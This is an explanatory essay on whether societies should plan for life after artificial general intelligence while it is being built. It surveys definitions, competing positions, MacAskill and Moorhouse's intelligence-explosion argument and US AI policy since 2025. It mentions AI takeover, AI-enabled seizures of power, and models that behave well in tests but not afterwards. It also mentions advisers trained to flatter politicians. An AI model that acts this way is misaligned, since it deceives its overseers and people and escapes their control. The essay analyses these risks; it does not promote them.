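# Planning for life after artificial general intelligence while it is still being built

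## What it means to plan for a world after AGI

Post-AGI planning means deciding now on institutions, policies or goals for a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most or all cognitive work about as well as capable humans. Several companies are trying to build it before anyone has settled who should control such systems, who should receive the income from them, or how people will live if machines can do their jobs. Some people think societies should work on these questions while AGI is being built. Others think the questions can wait, or that societies should work on something else.

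Work on AGI is already far along. On 29 September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said the company had reached its goal of an AI research intern (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026). In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof threw the mathematical world into disarray, according to Landymore (*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). On 30 November Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced that the company was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and the quality of alignment (a term explained below).

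Altman and Amodei both make large claims about where AI is going. OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Altman said in early December that its next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that one or two more years of the current trend would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Both men have a commercial interest in such claims, so a reader may discount their adjectives, but there is no such reason to discount the Riemann proof.

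### The terms

People disagree about the details of what AGI means. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American policy institute RAND, uses it for systems that can do most paid work, across many fields, at least as well as people do. The AI researcher François Chollet focuses instead on whether a system can efficiently learn skills that were not in its training data.

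The policy researcher Helen Toner points out that AI has improved unevenly. Current systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so they meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of the rest. If AI improved evenly, a system would meet all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them wouldn't matter much. Serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner would replace the term with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that could keep itself supplied with chips and energy without humans. That is good advice, but the term is everywhere in this debate, so the practical course is to check what each author means by it.

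Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, though definitions of this term vary too. Genewein and colleagues use a very demanding one, under which a superintelligence would reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem, and would do the job perhaps ten times faster. In US federal usage, the term may soon cover even ordinary chatbots. At the end of September 2026, President Donald Trump issued an executive order rebranding AI in general as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

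An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress that results when AI itself does the research that improves AI. Some arithmetic from Genewein and colleagues helps to show why anyone expects such a thing. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on computing about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of the algorithms about 3 times. Multiplied together these give a little over 11, which the researchers round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would mean a factor of ten billion. (How much more capable the systems would become is a separate and harder question, since each further gain in ability may need far more computing than the one before.)

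That is still ordinary exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays constant: dx/dt = kx. If better AI also speeds up the research, the growth rate rises as AI improves. In the simplest version, dx/dt = kx², and x reaches infinity at a finite date. In reality, shortages of energy, chips, data or good ideas would at some point bend the curve into an S. Nobody knows whether that would happen early, leaving a modest speed-up, or only after AI had gone far past human ability.

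Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. It is hard because developers train these systems rather than program them line by line, and a system can behave well in tests for reasons that no longer apply after testing.

Even people who share a definition of AGI can mean different things by "after" it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It then appears in widely used products and workplaces, and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread faster because companies distribute it over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two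 months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

The stage matters for planning because different measures have different deadlines. Security against theft or misuse has to be in place when a dangerous capability first exists, possibly before the public has heard of it, whereas labour policy can wait for evidence from the labour market. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that there will be one big step. If progress continues past human level, they expect a series of upheavals as AI brings breakthroughs in one field after another, so a plan for a single post-AGI world might need replacing within a few years.

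### Planning, forecasting and alignment

An aim becomes a plan only when someone decides who will do what, and the two are easy to confuse. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

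Forecasters try to work out when AGI will arrive, but people can plan for it without knowing the date. Sarma and colleagues compare the case with a crisis over Taiwan, for which defence officials prepare in detail without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government official and a venture capitalist can also accept the same forecast and act in opposite ways, because they want different things and can bear different losses. Forecasting helps planners most by identifying signals that they should change their plans. One signal that Sarma and colleagues suggest is the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anyone still relying on a long timeline would then have to reconsider it.

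Alignment and planning are easy to confuse because both are about making advanced AI turn out well. But an aligned system still pursues somebody's aims, and engineering cannot determine whose aims those should be. If a company builds a superintelligence that does exactly what the company's directors want, it has solved the alignment problem, but everyone else may be in serious trouble. Planning also depends on alignment, because a sensible scheme for sharing the income from AI is of little use if the AI systems that run the economy are pursuing something else. OpenAI's April 2026 principles also separate the two, listing "alignment, safety, or societal problems" as things the company may need to solve with governments and others before going further.

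Post-AGI planning concerns arrangements that no household can make on its own, such as tax law or the rules on who may run the most capable systems. The most obvious mistake is to confuse it with personal preparation. Somebody who saves more, or leaves a job in translation for one in nursing, is adjusting to a future that other people will decide.

### Five answers

Should societies do this planning while companies are still developing AGI? People give roughly five answers.

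Some people argue that planning for a world after AGI should happen now, alongside development. They expect AI to change faster than governments can write new rules, so they think preparation has to begin before the need is obvious. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. Most of the preparation they recommend might not be finished by then, which they take as a reason to hurry. They mainly want to build the ability to adapt, with responses ready for several possible futures.

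Others would align AI first and leave the other problems to it. They argue that a system much smarter than people, and reliably aligned with their interests, could design better tax codes and constitutions than anyone can today, so scarce talent should go into making the system reliable. Leaving a problem to be solved later with the help of more capable AI is called deferral, and its supporters disagree about which problems can wait that long.

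A third camp would build first and adapt later. Rules written before a technology's effects are known may fit it badly, and delay postpones the benefits and may let a rival country take the lead. The White House took roughly this position with AI companies on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

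Some people say nobody should build AGI, so the planning worth doing is planning how to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) pictures a driver doing 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not avert the danger, he argues: "You need to stop the car!" Some who agree with him add that planning for life after AGI makes the decision to build it seem settled.

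The last answer is to expect slower, more ordinary change and work on present problems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues describe the possibility that even AGI might affect society no more than the internet or the smartphone did, and slowly enough for people to adjust. Effort would then do more good addressing the faults of systems already in use.

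Few people hold only one of these answers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow their progress so that work on the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation to slow progress but calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Altman and Brockman think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want limits on it. Someone who expects AI to bring only ordinary change could still want a government to have an emergency plan ready.

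### Why the question has a time limit

A family that rents out its spare room can have the room back when the lease ends, but if it sells the house, it can't change its mind a year later, because the house belongs to someone else who may want to stay.

Many decisions about AI can be reversed. If a parliament sets the wrong tax on automated firms or pays for the wrong kind of retraining, a later parliament can correct it. Other decisions could lead to lock-in, meaning that an early choice about power or values becomes very hard to reverse. Examples include giving AI systems final authority over an army, or letting one company or government get so far ahead that nobody else could make it share power. Whoever gained from such a choice would have to consent to undoing it and would have the means to refuse, so planning can influence the choice only before it is made.

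How early planning has to start depends on how fast institutions act as well as how fast AI improves. Amodei observes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and that Congress can take several years to act on anything. So the time left to start on a law is shorter than the time until AGI. If AGI is three years away and the law takes four years to pass, it will be a year late even if work starts today. An intelligence explosion would make this worse, because the fastest changes would come at the end, when there would be the least time to respond.

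Deciding early is also risky, because people who have never seen a superintelligence could write bad rules for one, and those rules might get locked in. Partly for that reason, many AI safety advocates have so far pushed for measures that keep options open, including transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on how AI affects jobs. Amodei, whose company was one of those advocates, thinks these measures are not enough.

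Nobody knows how much time there is to plan. The company heads' estimate of one to four years, made in early 2026, would give the US Congress time to pass perhaps one serious law. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for what the survey called high-level machine intelligence, in which case ten more Congresses would have time to act. Their median date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116.

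## Can the planning wait? The 2025 paper "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

People who want to align AI first and leave the other problems to it must believe that those problems can wait. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that some can but many can't. William MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He and Fin Moorhouse work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might get safely through the arrival of very capable AI. By AGI they mean a system at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a much higher bar than the median human standard used by Genewein and colleagues.

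"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" claims that AI will speed up technology so much that people will face a century's worth of hard decisions within about ten years, and that some of these will come too early for AI to help with them.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a far riskier course. People would not think any faster, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

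The estimate behind this starts from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the level of technology, S the amount of research effort and g the yearly rate at which technology improves. Then

g = αS^0.75 / A^2.4

where α is a constant. The power on S is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number gives about 1.7 times the progress. The division by A^2.4 is there because people find the easy ideas first, and each advance makes the next one harder. Both exponents come from earlier work by economists.

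In this model, research effort that grows 4% a year, roughly the historical rate, improves technology by 1.25% a year. To make g ten times larger at once, S has to rise 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. New ideas then become scarce ten times as quickly, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year to hold the new speed. That is a factor of 29 over a decade, which multiplied by the initial 21.5 gives about 620. Effort can't really jump 21.5-fold overnight, though. If it grows steadily instead, it has to double every year, which is about 1,000-fold in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse then multiply by another ten to allow for laboratories, machinery and slow experiments, which brings the requirement to 10,000-fold.

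On the trends of early 2025, the combined research effort of AI systems was growing about 25-fold a year, because systems of a given ability were becoming roughly ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold. Once AI contributed as much to research as all human researchers do, a point the two men call parity, total research effort would grow nearly as fast as the AI part of it. They think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one.

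They then project the decade after parity. In their conservative scenario, companies can't train systems with any more computing power than before, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running AI doubles each year. Research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario AI also speeds up work on its own software, and effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold. Even the conservative figure is a thousand times the 10,000 they need. (In one later paragraph they put the low end at ten billion, but the growth rates in their own table give ten million.)

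### Where the estimate is weakest

The margin of a thousand depends on the formula. S^0.75 means that ten times more thinking always has the same proportional effect, however much thinking is already going on. But researchers might first take the work that splits up easily, leaving mostly work in which one experiment must finish before the next can start. Progress might then rise only with the logarithm of effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this possibility in a footnote, at the suggestion of the economist Phil Trammell. Ten million times the effort then raises yearly progress from 1.5% to 19.6%, or about 13 times, just above the threshold of ten. The original formula would at first have multiplied it by around 180,000. The logarithmic version also leaves out the growing scarcity of ideas, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once that effect is included.

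Their allowance for laboratories has a similar weakness. They assume that enough thought can make up for any shortage of equipment or time, with thought counting for about 70% of research. But MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him about the paper, that an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. More thinking would not shorten it. He and Moorhouse answer that progress is an average over many fields. Mathematics, computer science and the parts of biology that rely on simulation could advance quickly while drug trials remain slow, and AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing each experiment to be as informative as possible.

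The point about averages is right but incomplete, because a century of progress in mathematics would change the world less than a century of progress in weapons. MacAskill said in the same interview that knowing all of mathematics might matter less than the invention of the atomic bomb did.

Parity is also an assumption. The evidence for it in early 2025 was mostly test scores. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the tests use well-defined problems with quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose between research directions and may wait days for a result. The trends also depend on one another. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably stop paying for ever larger data centres.

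When 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill for the best counterarguments, he said that a true AI scientist may be much further off than he thinks, or that people may not allow things to move so fast. He pointed out that scientists could have cloned humans years ago, but the world decided against it without having a world government. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, don't share many of his views.

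So a century of technological progress in a decade is a serious possibility, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's "likely" is too strong, because changing the formula can nearly eliminate the result. Their argument about planning can still hold with a smaller speedup. Whether planning can wait depends on whether problems arrive before the AI that could help with them, and some would even if technology sped up threefold instead of tenfold.

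### What would arrive

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important decisions of such a decade "grand challenges". A decision qualifies if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the gap between painless human extinction and the best civilisation that people could build, though this is hard to measure.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" lists AI takeover first, followed by new weapons (one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar), a few people using AI to seize power, regimes making their values permanent, the moral and legal standing of AI systems, the ownership of resources in space, competition that rewards recklessness, and damage to people's ability to tell what is true. The list also includes opportunities, since people could fail to share the new wealth or use it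 well, and the last entry is for things nobody has thought of yet. Many of these would eventually come up without an intelligence explosion, but the explosion would make them arrive sooner and closer together.

### The case for leaving it to superintelligence

If the first superintelligence isn't aligned, it will take control, and any agreement people have reached about asteroid mining won't matter. If it is aligned, it can take on the other problems itself, and it may do in a week what would take a commission of experts ten years. Either way, what people work out about those problems today makes little difference. The outcome depends on whether the superintelligence is aligned, so the effort should go into alignment.

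There is a reasonable case for waiting. People who plan now don't know what the technology will look like, so they will prepare for some of the wrong things, and a superintelligence could later work out whatever they get right. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves give a good example of wasted effort. If AI will soon find promising drugs far faster than people can, a chemist who searches by hand today will make a difference only until then. Able people are also scarce, and those working on space law could be working on AI safety instead.

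The argument works if superintelligence arrives before the other problems do, if its help takes effect quickly and if everyone gets to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all three assumptions are often false.

### Problems that come before the help

A group could seize power without superintelligence if it had AI good enough to replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to go along. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before the danger of AI taking over by itself, because a takeover is easier with help from powerful humans. Once the group is in charge, nobody else can use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group will own it, and it may be perfectly aligned with the group's aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as a dilemma, since misaligned AGI and aligned AGI in the wrong hands both threaten catastrophe.

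Public debate could face the same problem. AI that can produce persuasive falsehoods tailored to any audience may well arrive before AI that can help people govern it.

Waiting for AI to help with a problem is safe only if the problem can be dealt with by the time it starts doing damage. Suppose that AI able to help will arrive in 4 years, that dealing with the problem will take another 2 years even with this help, and that the damage will start in 5 years. (These numbers are invented for illustration and are not MacAskill and Moorhouse's.) The problem would then be dealt with in 6 years, a year too late.

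People could close that gap by doing a year of the work in advance, getting the AI's help a year earlier, or delaying the problem by a year. All three are steps to take before the AI arrives, so anyone who wants to defer a problem safely may still have to plan for it.

Uncertainty makes waiting riskier than the averages suggest. Suppose the help is equally likely to come in 2 years or in 6, and the work then takes 2 years. The average wait for help is still 4 years, which would have the work finished in year 6, a year before a problem due in year 7. But there is an even chance that the help takes 6 years and the work is finished in year 8, a year late.

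Superintelligence might do little to shorten the 2 years in the middle. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that governments can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and people spend much of that time persuading each other. Officials also need time to learn about what they are deciding. Voters and company boards may have chosen the people in charge well before superintelligence exists. A political term lasts for years, and a board can need months to find a new chief executive. Since some leaders would use superintelligence for everyone's benefit and others for their own, it matters who is in charge when it arrives, and by then it may be too late to replace them.

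The best example of a problem that can be postponed is who should own other star systems. Countries could agree that, for now, nobody will send probes to settle beyond the solar system. This would prevent anyone from seizing those systems before there is time to consider the question with a superintelligence's help.

Other opportunities close because early rules set a pattern. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years largely unchanged. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted, based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants, that countries would make major new agreements about space by around 2027. Governments are also working out norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large a drone army anyone builds later. A bad rule could also last 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly address this by suggesting that some rules be temporary, or apply only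 once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

### Getting the help, and who gets it

Even problems that AI will eventually solve need some preparation, because people need to be able to use the AI. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, British and American civil servants on sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the general public. A minister could not use a superintelligent adviser while the department was still reviewing the data privacy rules. Governments can change those rules and train their staff now. Researchers can also collect the data that would let developers train AI for a particular job sooner, and a few months could matter a great deal at the height of an intelligence explosion.

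The AI adviser's character also matters. A developer can train a system to flatter politicians and serve their careers, or to question their assumptions and refuse to help them do harm. The standards companies write for today's models may carry over to much stronger ones. Leaders may still ignore good advice, because they already choose human advisers partly for loyalty, and free access to a wiser adviser won't change that.

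According to the deferral argument, "we" will use superintelligence to solve our problems, but anyone making that argument also needs to explain who "we" are. If only the heads of a few AI companies, or influential people in one country, have access to superintelligence, everyone else will find it hard to hold them to account.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technologies that reshape what people want, because both will probably come late in the intelligence explosion, when much better help is available. They would still like a few people to become experts in these technologies. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that leaving a problem to superintelligence is right "in many cases, but not in all".

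### A deal before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because the winner would have no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets superintelligence first. They argue that both might sign because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having all of it.

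Whether that is true depends on how much each extra bit of power is worth. Suppose, in another illustration that is not from the paper, that the value of a share is its square root, so the first few per cent matter most. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or 0.447, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. The country would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, since √0.04 is 0.2. Its stronger rival has an 80% chance of winning, so the race is worth 0.80 to it and it would accept any guaranteed share above 64%. Both would gain from any split that gives the weaker country between 4% and 36%.

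But if value rises in proportion to the share, a guaranteed 20% and a 20% chance of everything are both worth 0.20, so the deal no longer has an advantage. A country that wants to dominate so badly that it values the whole at more than five times as much as a fifth would rather race.

The square root may not describe a real government, because governments aren't racing to make their leaders comfortable. A government that fears its rival, or thinks the whole world should live by its principles, may want the last fifth of the world as much as the first. The square root is a reasonable guess for personal comfort. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, by some estimates, an average American on $60,000 a year is already two-thirds of the way to the best life money can buy, and $2 million a year would take them past 90%.

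Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. The winner would have the power to break its promise and, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, no remaining incentive to share. Signing early would only mean that the winner had to break a promise instead of declining to make one. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is "very challenging" and suggest that AI could help, for instance by running armies that both sides can verify will obey the treaty. The two countries would need that technology before the race ended, and the leader would have to let its rival inspect its most secret systems.

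A promise between rivals may be the weakest use of this idea. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, so that no single group controls them. That would hinder a would-be dictator even if others broke their promises. Within a country, too, almost everyone might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government. Existing courts and armies could uphold that rule for as long as humans staff them.

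### Does planning distract from alignment?

A blogger who summarised *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* found it "thoughtful, cogent, and persuasive", and hoped to be offered a job at Forethought. The most persistent critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion was Greg Colbourn, who thought the paper had skipped the one question that mattered. He wrote that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence even in principle, so AI takeover "trumps all the others". He put the probability of takeover at about 90% and called for a global moratorium.

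Moorhouse replied with an analogy to a wedding. A car crash on the way to the ceremony would ruin everything else the couple had planned, but that doesn't justify spending nearly the whole wedding budget on car safety. Colbourn answered that crashes are unlikely, and changed the analogy so that one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list think is a death trap. In that case, he said, the couple should spend the whole budget on stopping the launch.

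What divides them is mostly a probability, and Moorhouse worked out how much it matters. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another puts it at 1%. Other things being equal, the first will think that work on preventing takeover is 60 times as valuable as the second does. Work on the other problems pays off only if there is no takeover, and about that they disagree much less. The first gives it a 40% chance and the second 99%, so the pessimist values the work about 0.4 times as highly as the optimist. At Colbourn's 90% the figure would be about 0.1. So a pessimist should put more effort into preventing takeover and less into everything else, but the "everything else" doesn't become worthless until takeover is close to certain. (All this assumes that an extra hour of work goes equally far on either kind of problem.)

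Colbourn also argued that the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, and that plans for living with it are therefore redundant. If he is right, most alignment research is redundant too.

An extra hour of work may do more good on the neglected problems. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observed that a technical safety researcher could start on around $1 million a year at some companies, including shares, and that fellowships kept training more such people. Almost nobody was training people to work on AI-enabled coups or the rights of AI systems. He suggested that about 15% of people in effective altruism should work mainly on these newer problems, rising over time to 30% or more. He also thought the new fields couldn't yet absorb many people, so most of those interested should do something else for now and switch later. Following this advice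 would not mean abandoning alignment. MacAskill conceded that his case might look very weak to someone who thinks AI takeover is very probable, but said that several people with much higher estimates than his agreed with him.

Another worry is that the planning won't work. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* takes the problems as seriously as MacAskill does, but argues that researchers probably can't solve them within a decade. Some resemble philosophical questions on which there has been very little progress in 300 years. There are several such problems, and getting even one wrong could be catastrophic. On balance, the essay favors pausing AI development, though it argues that a pause is unlikely to be achievable. Another option would be to stop at human-level AI and use it to work on the remaining problems before anyone goes further. This would defer those problems,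 but people would have to arrange the stopping point in advance.

This criticism is strongest when the question is philosophical, such as which AI systems can suffer. It is much weaker against changing procurement rules or preventing any one group from controlling chip factories, because neither requires settling an ethical question first.

Some people who favour deferral would also leave it to early AGIs to work out how to align later ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, expresses doubt that early AGIs could do this quickly and points out that they may not be aligned or controllable themselves. It adds that other problems would need work during a halt even if alignment turned out to be easy. MacAskill agrees on this last point, and told 80,000 Hours that he expects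 an intelligence explosion to be too fast and would like to slow it down.

### What MacAskill and Moorhouse would do now

Several of their proposals would help people make better decisions in general, including about problems that nobody has foreseen. MacAskill and Moorhouse would start building AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, so that officials have them before events speed up. They want companies to settle in advance how an AI should behave in rare, high-stakes situations, such as when a president gives it an order that may violate the Constitution. They suggest agreeing on what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, because otherwise each advance may seem too small to act on. (Sarma and colleagues chose nearly the same signal.) Machine learning researchers could also form a union and refuse to work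 for companies or governments that cross certain lines, but they would need to do it soon, since they will have little leverage once AI can do their jobs.

For AI systems that may have feelings, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" mainly recommends research into which rights would make sense. For space, it mainly recommends a rule requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system.

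"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" lists some ways to slow the explosion down, including mandatory safety tests before release and a lead for the United States and its allies large enough to let them proceed carefully. It also suggests starting the explosion earlier, because if algorithms improve sooner, there will be less room for a sudden jump later. Colbourn called this "a terrible and reckless idea", because nobody knows exactly how close AI is to improving itself without human help. Colbourn's argument is stronger, and Moorhouse, who co-wrote the paper, said later in the discussion that he wouldn't try to speed up frontier AI in general.

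Few of these proposals are plans yet, because most leave open who will do what. For instance, MacAskill and Moorhouse want to empower responsible politicians and chief executives, but they don't explain who would decide which ones are responsible, and most would describe themselves that way. The most mundane proposals are the most complete. A government that wants its civil servants to use good AI, for example, knows which department has to change which rule.

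Much of the preparation for AGI is worth doing now even if AGI is decades away. A common complaint is that the case for it depends on short timelines, since officials who take an AI course this year will have retired if AGI arrives in 40 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse do think an intelligence explosion may well begin within a decade, but they reply that little is lost by doing much of the preparation if nothing happens, and that it has to be done early, just as home insurance has to be bought before a fire. Many of the problems also don't depend on AGI. Governments already use AI for surveillance, a few companies control the best models, and drones are getting cheaper. Rules that stop a small group from seizing power would be worth having in 2060, and so would officials who can tell good advice from flattery. Detailed laws on the rights of digital people could wait if AGI is far off, and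 might be better for the delay.

Very short timelines weaken the case for the proposals more than long ones do. MacAskill accepts in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that such work is less valuable if timelines are as short as three years. He argues that a 20-year-old student who went into AI safety in 2025 would not contribute much before 2028, which might be too late to affect whether the first superintelligence is aligned. If it is aligned, many of the other problems will still be there.

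## Does planning distract from building? United States federal policy since 2025

MacAskill and Moorhouse were mostly answering people who would put alignment first. Governments are more likely to hear a different complaint, that preparing for AI takes time away from building it. The United States is a good place to examine it, because several of the leading AI companies are American and the federal government has said since early 2025 that building comes first.

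### What Vance said in Paris

Vice President JD Vance set out the policy on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, part of a series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of safety, as Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR. He told the other governments that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building. He allowed that some safety concerns remained, but said that "focus matters", which is a brief form of the objection that planning distracts from building.

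*Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists Vance's four priorities: making American AI the world standard, avoiding excessive regulation by governments, keeping AI free of ideological bias, and ensuring that growth is good for workers. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reprinted his warning that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He credited America's "open regulatory environment" with its lead, and expected the country to attract over half of the $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028.

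In an extract published in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that AI leaders who talk about replacing workers "really miss the point".

R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a case for permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try a new technology without first proving it safe. That is an argument against regulation, but a government can plan without regulating anyone. For example, it could decide what it will do if a fifth of the country's office workers lose their jobs in two years.

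### What the Action Plan contains

The White House did publish a plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in July of that year. It describes a race for "global dominance" and has the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" It directs federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, consider a state's AI regulations before giving that state AI-related funding, exempt more data centre work from environmental review, and offer federal land for construction.

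The plan also contains a fair amount of preparation for AI's effects on workers. The Department of Labor is to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would publish regular analyses and "conduct scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels". Labor would also pay for rapid retraining of people who lose jobs to AI, and help states use emergency employment funds for workers whose jobs are at risk. The Treasury would make it easier for employers to pay for AI training tax-free.

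The White House wants agencies to add AI failures to their existing emergency procedures for cyberattacks because "prudent planning is required". The Defense Department would sign contracts giving it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would check whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Research institutions with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the White House wants this rule effectively enforced.

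The White House put building first, but it did have a plan. The plan mostly covers a world like the present one with better AI, and it does not mention AGI. Its introduction promises that AI will improve workers' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". The White House has therefore already settled on one outcome, although the Labor Department's researchers are supposed to consider a range of them. The plan offers nothing further if retraining fails because AI can also do the jobs people retrain for, and it has no provision for sharing the income from AI if wages fall.

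The worker provisions are also modest in legal terms. Retraining money comes from "available discretionary funding, where appropriate", and the pilot schemes use existing laws. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, notes that the document applies mainly to the government, so it gives companies few new duties. In *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticizes the Action Plan and several other proposals because nobody has publicly worked them through as detailed scenarios, which makes hidden contradictions more likely.

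### Testing the objection

The case for building first is stronger than the slogan. It rests on four claims: attention and talent are limited, rules written early fit badly, delay gives ground to China, and societies adapt well enough once they can see a technology's effects. The first three concern the drawbacks of planning. The fourth implies that little is lost by skipping it. The argument fails without this last claim, though people rarely state it.

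Talent is limited, but planning and building mostly need different people. A Census Bureau statistician who measures how many firms use AI would not otherwise be training language models. The overlap is in testing, since the researchers who can tell whether a model is dangerous are often the ones companies want to hire to improve it. The White House still asks agencies to recruit such people, so it must think testing justifies taking some of them away from building.

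Attention in Congress is scarcer. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. A bad AI bill could crowd out a better one, but it would be hard to argue that planning for AGI has kept Congress from helping people build it.

Good evidence supports the claim that early rules fit badly. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The proposal listed risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots did not fit the list because they can be put to almost any use, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the law passed in 2024. Early rules for AGI would probably fit even worse than that proposal did.

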